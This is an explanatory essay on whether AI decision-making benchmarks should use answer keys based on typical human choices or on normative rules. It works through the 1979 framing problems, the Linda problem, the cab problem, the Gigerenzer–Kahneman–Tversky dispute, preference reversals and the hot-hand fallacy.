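# Should AI decisions be benchmarked against typical human behavior or normative standards?

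## What are the two ways of scoring an AI's decision?

Researchers test how an AI system makes decisions with a benchmark, which is a set of problems and an answer key. The key can record what people do when they face the same problems (a descriptive standard) or what they ought to do (a normative standard). A model gets the same score from either key where people reliably do what they ought to, but different scores where people are inconsistent. For example, people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and they say they value their privacy but readily disclose personal data, which researchers call the privacy paradox. The choice of key matters in practice because large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing, now stand in for human subjects in research and act on people's behalf.

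### One pair of problems, three answer keys

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of problems that illustrates the conflict. In the gain problem, a person receives 1,000 on top of whatever they own, then chooses between a sure 500 more and a coin flip for another 1,000. In the loss problem, the person receives 2,000, then chooses between a sure loss of 500 and a coin flip that may lose 1,000. Of the 70 people who answered the gain problem, 84 percent took the sure 500, while 69 percent of the 68 who answered the loss problem took the coin flip.

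The two problems offer the same final amounts. The sure option leaves the person 1,500 richer both times, and the coin flip leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal chances. Different people answered the two problems, so the percentages give only a minimum for how many individuals would contradict themselves. If the two groups were alike, at most 31 percent could have taken the sure option both times and at most 16 percent the coin flip both times, so at least 53 percent would have switched. The sums in the 1979 problems were hypothetical, though Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report that experiments with real payoffs have confirmed effects of this kind.

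Suppose three models answer the pair many times. The majority copier always gives the most popular human answer, which is the sure option in the gain problem and the coin flip in the loss problem. The consistent model takes the sure option in both. The sampler reproduces the human percentages, taking the sure option in 84 percent of runs on the gain problem and 31 percent on the loss problem, and its choice in one problem doesn't affect its choice in the other.

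| Model | Agreement with the most popular answer | Match to the human percentages (100 = perfect, 0 = no better than an even split) | Same choice in both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority copier | 100% | 11 | 0% |
| Consistent model | 50% | −60 | 100% |
| Sampler | 76.5% | 100 | 37% |

A different model ranks first on each key. The consistent model ranks last on both human keys, and when scored against the human percentages, it does worse than a model that splits its answers evenly.

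The middle column follows a formula that Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, apply to 20 sets of human survey and experimental data. It starts from the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the gaps between the share of people and the share of model answers on each option. With only two options, that is simply the gap on either one. The score is then

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split)).

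Hu and colleagues average the denominator over a whole dataset because it would be zero for any single question on which people split evenly. In the pair above, an even split differs from the human shares by 34 and 19 percentage points, or 26.5 on average. The majority copier differs by 16 and 31, an average of 23.5, so it scores 100 × (1 − 23.5/26.5), or about 11. The consistent model differs by 16 and 69, an average of 42.5, so it scores about −60.

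### What expected utility theory asks for

The consistency key comes from expected utility theory, which holds that a rational agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, an option with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, has the value

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

where u is the agent's own utility function, the measure of how much each outcome is worth to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the conditions under which an agent's preferences fit this formula. The agent must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must not run in a circle. If P is at least as good as Q and Q at least as good as R, some gamble between P and R must be exactly as good as Q. And if P is at least as good as Q, mixing each of them with the same chance of some R must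 leave their order unchanged.

For an agent who already owns w, the sure option in the gain problem is worth u(w + 1,500) and the coin flip is worth ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000). The loss problem yields the same two expressions, so whichever option is better in one problem is better in the other. Which option that is depends on the shape of u. An agent for whom each extra unit of money matters less than the last will take the sure option, and one for whom each extra unit matters more will take the coin flip. The theory allows both. (An agent who is exactly indifferent can even switch between problems without breaking any rule.)

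Benchmark designers sometimes require more than expected utility theory does. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the same pair of problems to twelve language models and sorted the answers into "rational", "human-like" and "other". They counted answers as rational only if the model chose the sure option in both problems. A model that took the coin flip both times was classed as "other", along with models that reversed the human pattern, although a consistent gambler satisfies expected utility theory just as well. Their scoring therefore combines expected utility theory with an assumption that a rational agent dislikes risk. That assumption may be sensible for a financial adviser, but it is a further norm that needs its own defense.

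Counting final amounts also involves an assumption, because the formula takes the list of outcomes as given and somebody has to decide whether "ending up with 1,500" and "losing 500 of the 2,000" describe the same outcome. The standard theory settles this with what Tversky and Kahneman call description invariance, the rule that equivalent wordings of a choice should produce the same preferences. Their prospect theory, which they built to describe people, drops this rule. In prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. A sure gain of 500 is then worth more than half as much as a gain of 1,000, which favors taking it, while a sure loss of 500 hurts more than half as much as a loss of 1,000, which favors the gamble. That fits both of the majority choices from 1979. Psychologists and philosophers have argued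 for decades over whether people who choose this way are making an error.

### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive

Prospect theory and expected utility theory serve different purposes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of difference with arithmetic. A descriptive theory of arithmetic covers how people add, including their mistakes. The normative standard is a set of axioms that determines the correct sum. A prescriptive theory covers how to help a particular learner get closer to the correct sum, given what that learner can manage. The same axioms apply to children and adults, but they need different lessons, and a six-year-old would not be taught to add from the axioms themselves.

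In the 1979 pair, the descriptive standard is the set of percentages and the normative standard is consistency across the two problems. Prescriptive advice might be to add the opening gift to every outcome before choosing. Good advice can look quite unlike the norm it serves, and simply restating the norm may not help. For example, Bini and colleagues gave language models a four-step recipe for computing expected utility, which did little more than spell out the theory, and the models' answers did not become more rational.

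### Which people, and which of their answers?

"What people do" can mean several things. The simplest target is the most common answer, which Bini and colleagues use for their human-like category. That target leaves out everyone outside the majority. For example, an answer key that records "coin flip" for the loss problem omits the 31 percent who accepted the sure loss.

An average keeps some of that information, but it may not describe anyone. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, give the example of The Dress, a photograph that some people see in one pair of colors and others in another. Averaging the answers makes people look unsure, when each viewer is quite certain. They recommend comparing models with the full distribution of human answers, and also asking individuals for graded judgments and for their confidence, because disagreement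 between people is different from one person's uncertainty. Even a full distribution depends on who was asked. Hu and colleagues score models against everyone who answered a question, and separately against narrower groups such as people of a certain age.

The target can also be one individual. A digital twin is a model built from one person's answers to answer new questions as that person would. The ceiling on its accuracy is below 100 percent because people do not always answer the same question the same way. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which covers over 2,000 people, participants who answered the same questions again matched their earlier answers 81.72 percent of the time, and their digital twins matched them 71.72 percent of the time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how some researchers therefore divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 1.0 then means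 that the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier do.

These scores can overstate how much a model has captured about an individual. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins built from rich personal data reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only each person's demographics and 0.629 for random answers. Demographics alone were therefore enough for nearly all of the improvement over random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, where a model can keep its average error low by predicting answers close to the typical ones. A benchmark for individuals therefore has to check that the model predicts a person's answers better than a guess based on their group.

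An answer key written by experts records human behavior, but it usually stands in for a norm, because benchmark designers choose experts they expect to be right. It works well only when experts perform close to the best anyone could. Machine-learning researchers, for instance, have treated human error rates on some perception tasks as an estimate of the lowest possible error. On other tasks, a simple method can do better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl found in the 1950s that statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians' intuitive judgment did.

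Some answer keys have no clear source. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge a sample of items from nine published benchmarks on subjects such as moral permissibility, irony and social support. Each item had a single "correct" label. People agreed with the labels 69.7 percent of the time on average, but only 45 percent of the time on the social support items, where guessing would give 50 percent. Those labels are a bad record of what people think, and it is hard to say what else would make them correct on questions like whether a remark is supportive.

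### Which norm?

Normative standards vary at least as much. One is coherence, which is consistency among one's own judgments and choices, such as taking the same option in both of the 1979 problems or never rating "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone. Another is correspondence, which is the fit between judgments and the world, measured by accuracy or success. A forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance of rain and a 99 percent chance of no rain every day of a wet month is coherent but badly wrong.

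The two can also conflict. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, which is wasteful if the computing costs more than the prize. Accuracy can also mislead. If fewer than 3 percent of card transactions are fraudulent, a program that labels every transaction legitimate is more than 97 percent accurate but catches no fraud. To choose a sensible measure, a designer has to know what the predictions are for and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

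Other norms come from ethics, law and the rules of a group. *Follow the Norm* (2026) uses a language model to score whether answers are correct under a stated reference norm and whether the action fits the rule that the answer invokes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) scores models in military scenarios on whether they respect the limits that international humanitarian law places on targeting. *GAIN* (2026) presents conflicts between an organization's rules and its business goals. When nothing in the scenario pushed them to break the rule, people followed it in 71.8 percent of cases and broke it in 10.9 percent. A model that always complied would therefore score perfectly against the rule but imitate these people poorly.

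### Human-like and human-level

Reports that a model "performs like a human" can refer to either kind of score. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which match or exceed people's accuracy, from human-like systems, which resemble people in their pattern of answers, including their errors and uncertainty. A calculator is far above human level at multiplication but is not human-like, because it doesn't make human errors such as forgetting to carry a digit. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly reports that language models did well on psychologists' decision tasks but did not decide as people do.

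The term "human-like" has limits even when a benchmark uses it carefully. Ying and colleagues apply it only to behavior, so a model could qualify even if it reaches its answers by an entirely different process than people do. Bini and colleagues use it more narrowly, for answers that match the majority and are also irrational. When most people get a question right, their scheme counts a model that agrees with the majority as rational rather than human-like.

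The same behavior can therefore be right for one job and wrong for another. Suppose a pension fund wants to know how its members will react to two descriptions of the same investment. A model that treats the descriptions alike will miss the effect the fund is asking about, and the majority copier or the sampler would serve it better. But if a member asks which investment to pick, a model that behaves like the majority copier will give advice that depends on whether the brochure describes the investment in terms of gains or losses, so whoever writes the brochure can influence the advice.

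The same training may not help a model score well both ways. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared models before and after training to produce responses that human raters approve of. After this training, the models were usually worse at predicting what people did in repeated bargaining and persuasion games, where players bluff and retaliate, but usually better at predicting choices in one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people stay closer to what textbook theory prescribes.

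## When does breaking a rule of logic or probability count as an error?

Kahneman and Tversky regarded the switch between the two 1979 problems as an error, and their research program, called heuristics and biases, collected many others. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, describe the program's usual method. Researchers pick a rule from logic, probability or decision theory that they assume rational people follow. They write a story problem to which the rule applies and count how many people's answers break it. Then they call these violations a bias and look for its cause in people's minds. The method never tests the rule. A benchmark with a normative answer key has the same design, so objections to the method also apply to the benchmark.

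The program's best-known critic is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) credits it with making judgment under uncertainty a central topic of psychology but argues that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that he had misrepresented their position and ignored critical evidence. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied in the same journal issue that Kahneman and Tversky were imposing needlessly narrow norms on everyone else.

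### The Linda problem

Much of the dispute concerns a question about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked people which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. When these were the only two options, 85 percent chose the second.

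Call "Linda is a bank teller" A and "Linda is active in the feminist movement" B. Every bank teller either is or isn't active in the movement, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because P(A) also includes the probability of A without B, which can't be below zero. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman called the popular answer the conjunction fallacy. They explained it by representativeness, a rule of thumb in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits the description. Adding "feminist" makes the bank teller resemble Linda more, even though it can't make the statement more probable.

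Gigerenzer (2005), in *I Think, Therefore I Err*, quotes their view that people who break such a simple rule cannot be expected to obey harder ones that depend on it, such as maximizing expected utility. Other writers later blamed the fallacy for the public's fear of nuclear accidents and for blunders in American security policy.

### Does the rule apply to a single person?

Gigerenzer's first objection draws on frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in some class that turn out a certain way. Because Linda is a single case, a strict frequentist would say that "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning, so no answer about it can violate probability theory.

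Gigerenzer made the same argument about overconfidence. In a typical experiment, people say which of two cities is larger and how sure they are. When they say they are 100 percent sure, they may be right only 80 percent of the time. Gigerenzer also asked people, after 50 such questions, how many they thought they had got right, and the overconfidence disappeared. He concluded that confidence in one answer differs from a frequency over many answers, and that a mismatch between them need not be an error.

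Kahneman and Tversky replied that this approach was far too restrictive, because some of the most important decisions people make concern events that happen to them only once. They asked how a patient would feel on learning that when a surgeon says she is 99 percent confident of a full recovery, she is right only 75 percent of the time. They accepted the finding about the 50 questions. According to Collins's review *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, which quotes the exchange at length, they had already distinguished an "inside view" of a particular case from an "outside view" that treats it as one of many, and predicted that the two would give different estimates.

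Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, add that even if frequentism is correct, the people in these experiments still made a mistake. If the question about Linda is meaningless, they should have responded "Huh?" instead of giving a number. By the same reasoning, the experimenter would also have been wrong to ask for one.

### What did people take "probable" to mean?

A simpler objection is that people may have answered a different question. Gigerenzer (2001), in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?*, points out that dictionaries list several meanings of "probable", including "plausible" and "supported by evidence", and that only a few match the mathematical one. Listeners also assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant, but Linda's biography is irrelevant to the mathematical question because the inequality holds whatever she studied. A sensible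 listener could therefore conclude that the experimenter is asking which description fits her better, and answering that question does not violate the inequality.

Asking for numbers of people removes this ambiguity. The revised question asks how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. Violations fall from about 80 percent to between 0 and 20 percent. When Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people to paraphrase the task for someone else, those given the original version mostly used words such as "plausible" and "conceivable", while those given the revised version mostly used mathematical terms.

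Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had themselves discovered that people make fewer of these errors when they work with counts. Their 1983 paper described a health survey and asked how many of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. When people answered in percentages, 65 percent broke the rule by giving the second group a higher figure than the first. When they answered in numbers out of 100, 25 percent did, and reversing the order of the questions cut this to 11 percent. Kahneman and Tversky argued that counting helps people notice that one group lies inside the other. If so, the frequency version works as a hint, and people who break the rule without it have made a mistake.

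They also argued that people make large errors in frequency judgments when the hint is missing. They asked people to estimate how many seven-letter words with "n" as their sixth letter appear in four pages of text and, later in the same questionnaire, how many seven-letter words end in "ing". Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times as high. In another test, Stanford students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda were "bank tellers" and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". Of those who saw both questions, 64 percent obeyed the rule. When separate groups saw one question each, the group asked about feminist bank tellers gave significantly higher estimates.

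Gigerenzer objected that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a drug trial proves nothing because no patient took both drugs, and Collins agrees with them. They are right that at least one group's typical estimate must have been wrong, because there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. But this shows that a group was inaccurate, not that any person in it was inconsistent.

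The Stanford question can also be read another way. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only the colleagues who are also friends. Gigerenzer reports that violations largely disappear when "as well as" replaces "and". The ambiguity could explain the Stanford result, but it cannot explain the one about "ing" words. Tversky and Kahneman also found violations in bets with real payoffs, which count against a purely verbal explanation because a bet does not depend on what anyone means by "probable". The 85 percent therefore probably includes some people who misjudged the probabilities and some who answered a different question, and the original experiment cannot separate them.

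### Do statisticians agree on the right answer?

Some problems have a disputed answer key. In the cab problem, 85 percent of a city's cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. A cab hits someone at night, and a witness says it was blue. In a test, the witness identified each color correctly 80 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman computed the probability that the cab was blue with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

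P(blue, given "blue") = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed in 1983 that this answer depends on facts the problem leaves out. A witness who knows that most cabs are green may need clearer evidence before saying "blue" than one who thinks the colors are equally common. The test used equal numbers of each color, so the witness may have behaved differently on the night of the accident. According to Gigerenzer, reasonable assumptions about the witness give answers from 0.2 to 0.8. He also points out that statisticians disagree more deeply on other problems. For example, when police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, some statisticians hold that a match is weaker evidence if the database is large, and others hold the opposite.

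Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism", meaning that he would not accept any standard for such judgments. Gigerenzer rejects the label as nonsense and says he wants better norms, designed for the problem at hand.

The cab problem is weaker evidence that statistical norms conflict than it appears. Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, notes that Birnbaum never said conflicting norms apply to it. Birnbaum argued that inferring the witness's accuracy at the accident from the court's test requires a theory of how witnesses behave. The question doesn't supply one, so a benchmark that copies it with 0.41 as the only correct answer is also flawed. The benchmark's designers could state how the witness behaves, or accept any answer that follows from a reasonable assumption about it.

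### Does the content change the norm?

Gigerenzer's broadest complaint is that the program uses "content-blind" norms. Researchers start with a rule, add a story, and treat the story as irrelevant to the right answer. In formal logic, "Jack and Joan got married and they had a baby" means the same as "Jack and Joan had a baby and they got married", but any competent listener hears a difference.

An experiment by Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug shows how much the story can matter. People read the rule that an employee who works on the weekend gets a day off during the week. They then saw four cards, each showing whether a former employee had worked on the weekend on one side and whether that employee had gotten a day off on the other. They had to turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation. Logic requires checking "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off". Of the people told to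 imagine themselves as employees, 75 percent chose those two. Most of those told to imagine themselves as the employer chose the opposite pair, "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off". They failed the logic test because each group looked for ways the other side could cheat it, which is what an employer would care about.

The same complaint applies to base rates, which are the shares of each type in a population. Kahneman and Tversky told people that personality sketches had been drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. One sketch said nothing useful about the man's profession, yet the median answer was a 50 percent chance that he was an engineer, the same as among people told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) points out that the sketches were invented. When Gigerenzer's group let people draw descriptions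 from a real urn, the participants paid attention to the base rates.

In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky conceded that people sometimes use base rates much more than participants did in the original study, but maintained that people generally use them less than Bayes' rule requires.

A medical example supports both sides. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and 5 percent of healthy people test positive for it. If the test catches every case, about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one, so someone with a positive result has about a 2 percent chance of being ill. When researchers asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School to estimate this chance, 18 percent came close, and 45 percent said 95 percent. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem in terms of numbers of people, 76 percent of their participants got it right. The wording clearly matters,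 but a doctor who tells a healthy patient that they are almost certainly ill has made a serious mistake, whatever caused it.

### Why should confidence obey the rules at all?

Vranas accepts one of Gigerenzer's complaints, that researchers had assumed their norms instead of justifying them. Gigerenzer also argued that the popularity of frequentism puts the burden of proof on anyone who applies probability rules to single cases. To clear up a misunderstanding, Vranas reports that Gigerenzer confirmed to him that he does not claim frequentism is true.

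Vranas tries to meet that burden. He argues that people have degrees of confidence in statements about single events, whatever we call them, and that it is unreasonable to be highly confident both that Linda is a bank teller and that she isn't. He then cites several arguments that degrees of confidence should obey the probability rules. One set of theorems shows that anyone whose preferences meet simple conditions, such as not being circular, chooses as an expected utility maximizer with consistent probabilities would. Two other arguments can be illustrated with Linda.

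Suppose someone is 10 percent confident that Linda is a bank teller and 30 percent confident that she is a feminist bank teller, and treats these as fair prices for bets. A bookmaker sells them a ticket for 30 that pays 100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and buys a ticket from them for 10 that pays 100 if she is a bank teller. They lose money whatever the truth is, which philosophers call a Dutch book. The other argument is about accuracy. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any set of confidence levels that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them is closer to the truth in every possible case. The table uses squared error to measure closeness, which is the square of the gap between each confidence level and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), added up over the two statements.

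| What Linda turns out to be | Result of the bets | Squared error of 10% and 30% | Squared error of 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | −20 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | −120 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Not a bank teller | −20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Someone who changed their estimates from 10 and 30 percent to 20 percent for both would be more accurate in every row. Vranas concedes that a Dutch book shows only that people can lose money, since they may never meet the bookmaker, but Joyce's argument doesn't depend on a bookmaker.

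Gigerenzer argued that a rule becomes a norm only when someone has justified it for a particular kind of situation. He describes a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 percent probability of a sexual problem. Many thought they would have problems in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters, but the psychiatrist meant that 30 to 50 percent of patients would have a problem. A quiz will also make people with sensible knowledge look overconfident if it is full of pairs like Rome and New York, where the warmer city lies further north. A review of 130 studies found no overconfidence across the 35 that had sampled their questions at random.

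These are good reasons to find out what people are judging before scoring them, but they don't undermine the conjunction rule. A patient who is thinking of sexual encounters should still not consider "a problem and a headache" more probable than "a problem". Vranas distinguishes such rules from statistical norms such as "use the base rate", which depend on how the data were collected. Evaluators can apply the conjunction rule to anyone who has understood the question as one about probability. For the cab problem or the engineers, they also have to get the facts of the situation right.

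### Consistent beliefs and true beliefs

Even a sound rule may not be worth much attention. Arkes and colleagues argue that it matters more whether beliefs match the world than whether they are coherent. Someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 percent chance that it does, is coherent. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki delayed treatment because of a similar belief, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9 percent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two add up to 100.9 percent, but would have supported treatment.

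The example doesn't show that incoherence helps, since probabilities of 99.45 and 0.55 percent would be coherent and slightly more accurate. In practice, it matters which fault does more damage, and here the false belief plainly does more than the incoherence.

Coherence might still be a sign of accuracy, which would make it useful to test when nobody knows the true answer. Arkes and colleagues found only one study that compared the two for an important decision. Its researchers asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about prostate cancer screening, and checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is only one study on one topic, but it is a reason to be wary of treating a model's consistency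 as evidence that it knows the facts.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent people can lose money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap to something they like better. A trader can sell them the same three swaps indefinitely, which makes them a "money pump". Arkes and colleagues searched for articles on the subject and found 107, none of which demonstrated a real person being exploited repeatedly in this way.

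They also searched for work on preference reversals, which occur when people choose one option but put a higher price on another. In a well-known example, one gamble offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average, but many people would rather play the safer gamble while setting a higher price on the riskier one.

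A trader can exploit this inconsistency. Suppose someone with $2 prefers the safe gamble to the risky one, but values the safe one at $3 and the risky one at $5. The trader sells them the risky gamble for $5, leaving them $3 in debt. The trader then swaps it for the safe gamble, which they prefer, and buys that back for $3. The person ends up with no gamble and has lost their $2. Economists call profiting from inconsistent prices arbitrage.

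The search produced 1,036 articles, of which only four tested whether people paid for their reversals. All four exposed participants to arbitrage:

| Experiment | What happened under arbitrage |
|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) | The average cost of a reversal fell by 39%, but reversals became no rarer |
| Chu and Chu (1990) | Reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades and, in a group with no limit on trades, from 55 to 1 after three |
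| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) | The rate of reversals fell from 33% to half that after three rounds, and below 5% after the ninth |
| Cherry and Shogren (2007) | After three rounds, reversals had disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants |

Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence is costly or, if it is, that people fail to learn to avoid it. The four experiments support the second half of that claim better than the first. People learn from arbitrage because they lose money, and they would have had no reason to change a harmless habit. Most participants gave up their reversals once they had to pay for them, which suggests that the reversals were not considered preferences that they thought worth the money.

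That is still not the same as accepting the general rule. Participants may only have learned to lower a price that kept losing them money. In the 1985 experiment, reversals stayed as common as before but cost participants less money. Evidence from experiments without arbitrage is mixed. In one, reversals dropped substantially over five rounds of auctions, but in another they didn't diminish over six rounds with real money.

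The other 1,032 articles provide no evidence either way, because the researchers did not measure costs. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Gigerenzer's later account is less careful, because it describes a search of more than a thousand articles that found no evidence that such violations matter, without mentioning how few had tested for costs.

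Incoherence therefore seems to do little harm to people who rarely meet a trader who tries to exploit them and who learn quickly when they do. An AI agent that makes purchases for thousands of customers might have neither protection. If it keeps no memory from one customer to the next, a seller who discovers a reversal in its preferences can exploit it repeatedly.

### When is it sensible to break a rule?

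Some violations are not mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing depends on whether there is a second apple, which breaks the rule that adding an option should not change how someone ranks the others. One can save the rule by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different outcomes. But only someone who knows about manners would think to describe them that way, so we cannot tell from the rule alone whether the guest was irrational.

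Full consistency can also take too much work. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Checking every pair of those 3,000 beliefs for contradictions would mean 4,498,500 comparisons. At one second each, that would take about 156 eight-hour days. They put it at over six years, which appears to be a slip. Checking pairs would also miss some contradictions, because three beliefs can conflict when no two of them do.

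Arkes and colleagues prefer to judge a decision strategy by how well it works in the environment where someone uses it, a standard called ecological rationality. A researcher identifies a person's goal, the available strategies and the structure of the environment, then works out which strategy best reaches the goal under which conditions. The researcher doesn't assume a rule in advance, but someone still has to choose the goal.

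Strategies of a type that can produce circular preferences can still predict accurately. One example is take-the-best, which predicts which of two options will do better. It compares the options on the most useful clue and, if they differ, picks the one that clue favors and ignores the other clues. If they tie, it moves to the next clue. If the clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to only 7 and can't outweigh the first, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as a formula that weighs all the clues. In a study of 51 environments, this condition or one of two similar ones held in 90 to 97 percent of comparisons. When people have to estimate the weights from little data, take-the-best is often more accurate than the formula.

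In other settings, people need consistency. In one study, 27 legal professionals and 127 advanced law students judged two rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. Among the professionals, 45 percent found the defendant guilty when the statistics were given as conditional probabilities, compared with 32 percent when the same information was given as numbers of people. Defendants have a right to equal treatment, so a verdict that depends on the expert witness's choice of format is a failure even if nobody can say which verdict was correct. It would likewise be a failure if an AI system that screens loan or benefit applications made decisions that depended on the format of the information.

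### Small worlds

Leonard Savage confined expected utility theory to "small worlds", such as a lottery or a game of roulette, in which a person knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. When a company launches a new product, something may happen that nobody has thought of. In chess, the rules are fixed, but nobody can compute the best move. According to Gigerenzer, Savage said it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory to cases like these.

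Expected utility theory can supply an answer key for only some problems. A benchmark can reasonably use it to score choices between lotteries. But the calculated optimum for a business plan depends on a simplified model of the business, so a plan that departs from that optimum may account for something the model omits.

But Savage's restriction does not excuse every violation. The 1979 problems list all their outcomes and probabilities, so they clearly qualify as small worlds. And the conjunction rule holds even when people cannot foresee the future, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

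### How much do the two camps disagree?

Samuels and colleagues think that both sides' rhetoric has exaggerated their disagreement. In their more careful statements, Kahneman and Tversky claim only that people often use error-prone rules of thumb. Gigerenzer and his allies claim that people reason well about many problems, not all. These claims are compatible. Gigerenzer has also spent years teaching doctors to convert probabilities into frequencies so that they diagnose more accurately. Samuels and colleagues argue that this training makes sense only if the doctors were making errors before it.

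The argument works for the doctors, whose answers were inaccurate. It works less well for the psychiatrist's patients, who understood the risk better after the psychiatrist changed the wording, but whose earlier misunderstanding came from the original wording rather than from bad reasoning.

Gigerenzer replies that the dispute is about what the standard should be, and that Samuels and colleagues missed the point by treating it as one about how often people fall short of the standard. They did recognize some of this, because the disagreements they consider real include whether probability theory gives a single correct answer to problems like the one about the engineers and whether it applies to single events. An answer key depends on how those disagreements are resolved. Two researchers could agree on how people respond to the cab problem and still score a model's answer of 0.6 differently.

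## Can human behavior show that the standard is wrong?

Critics of the cab problem found a gap in the question. Sometimes researchers instead get the answer wrong, and the people they accuse of an error may be closer to the truth. This happened with the hot hand, the belief held by nearly every basketball fan that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one.

### The hot hand

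Basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University. Most took 100 shots each, from a distance where they were expected to make about half. On average, the players hit 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses. The researchers could not distinguish this gap from chance and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, a view most academics shared for three decades.

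The test assumed that a player without a hot hand would do equally well after hits and after misses. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) proved this assumption wrong. We can see why with three flips of a fair coin, by calculating for each possible sequence the share of heads among the flips that come straight after a head.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
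|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have at least one flip to count. The average share of heads is therefore

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42 percent. There is nothing wrong with the coin. Pooling the flips from all the sequences gives 4 heads out of 8. The average share is lower because every sequence has the same weight, however many flips it contributes. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTT, which contributes a single tail.

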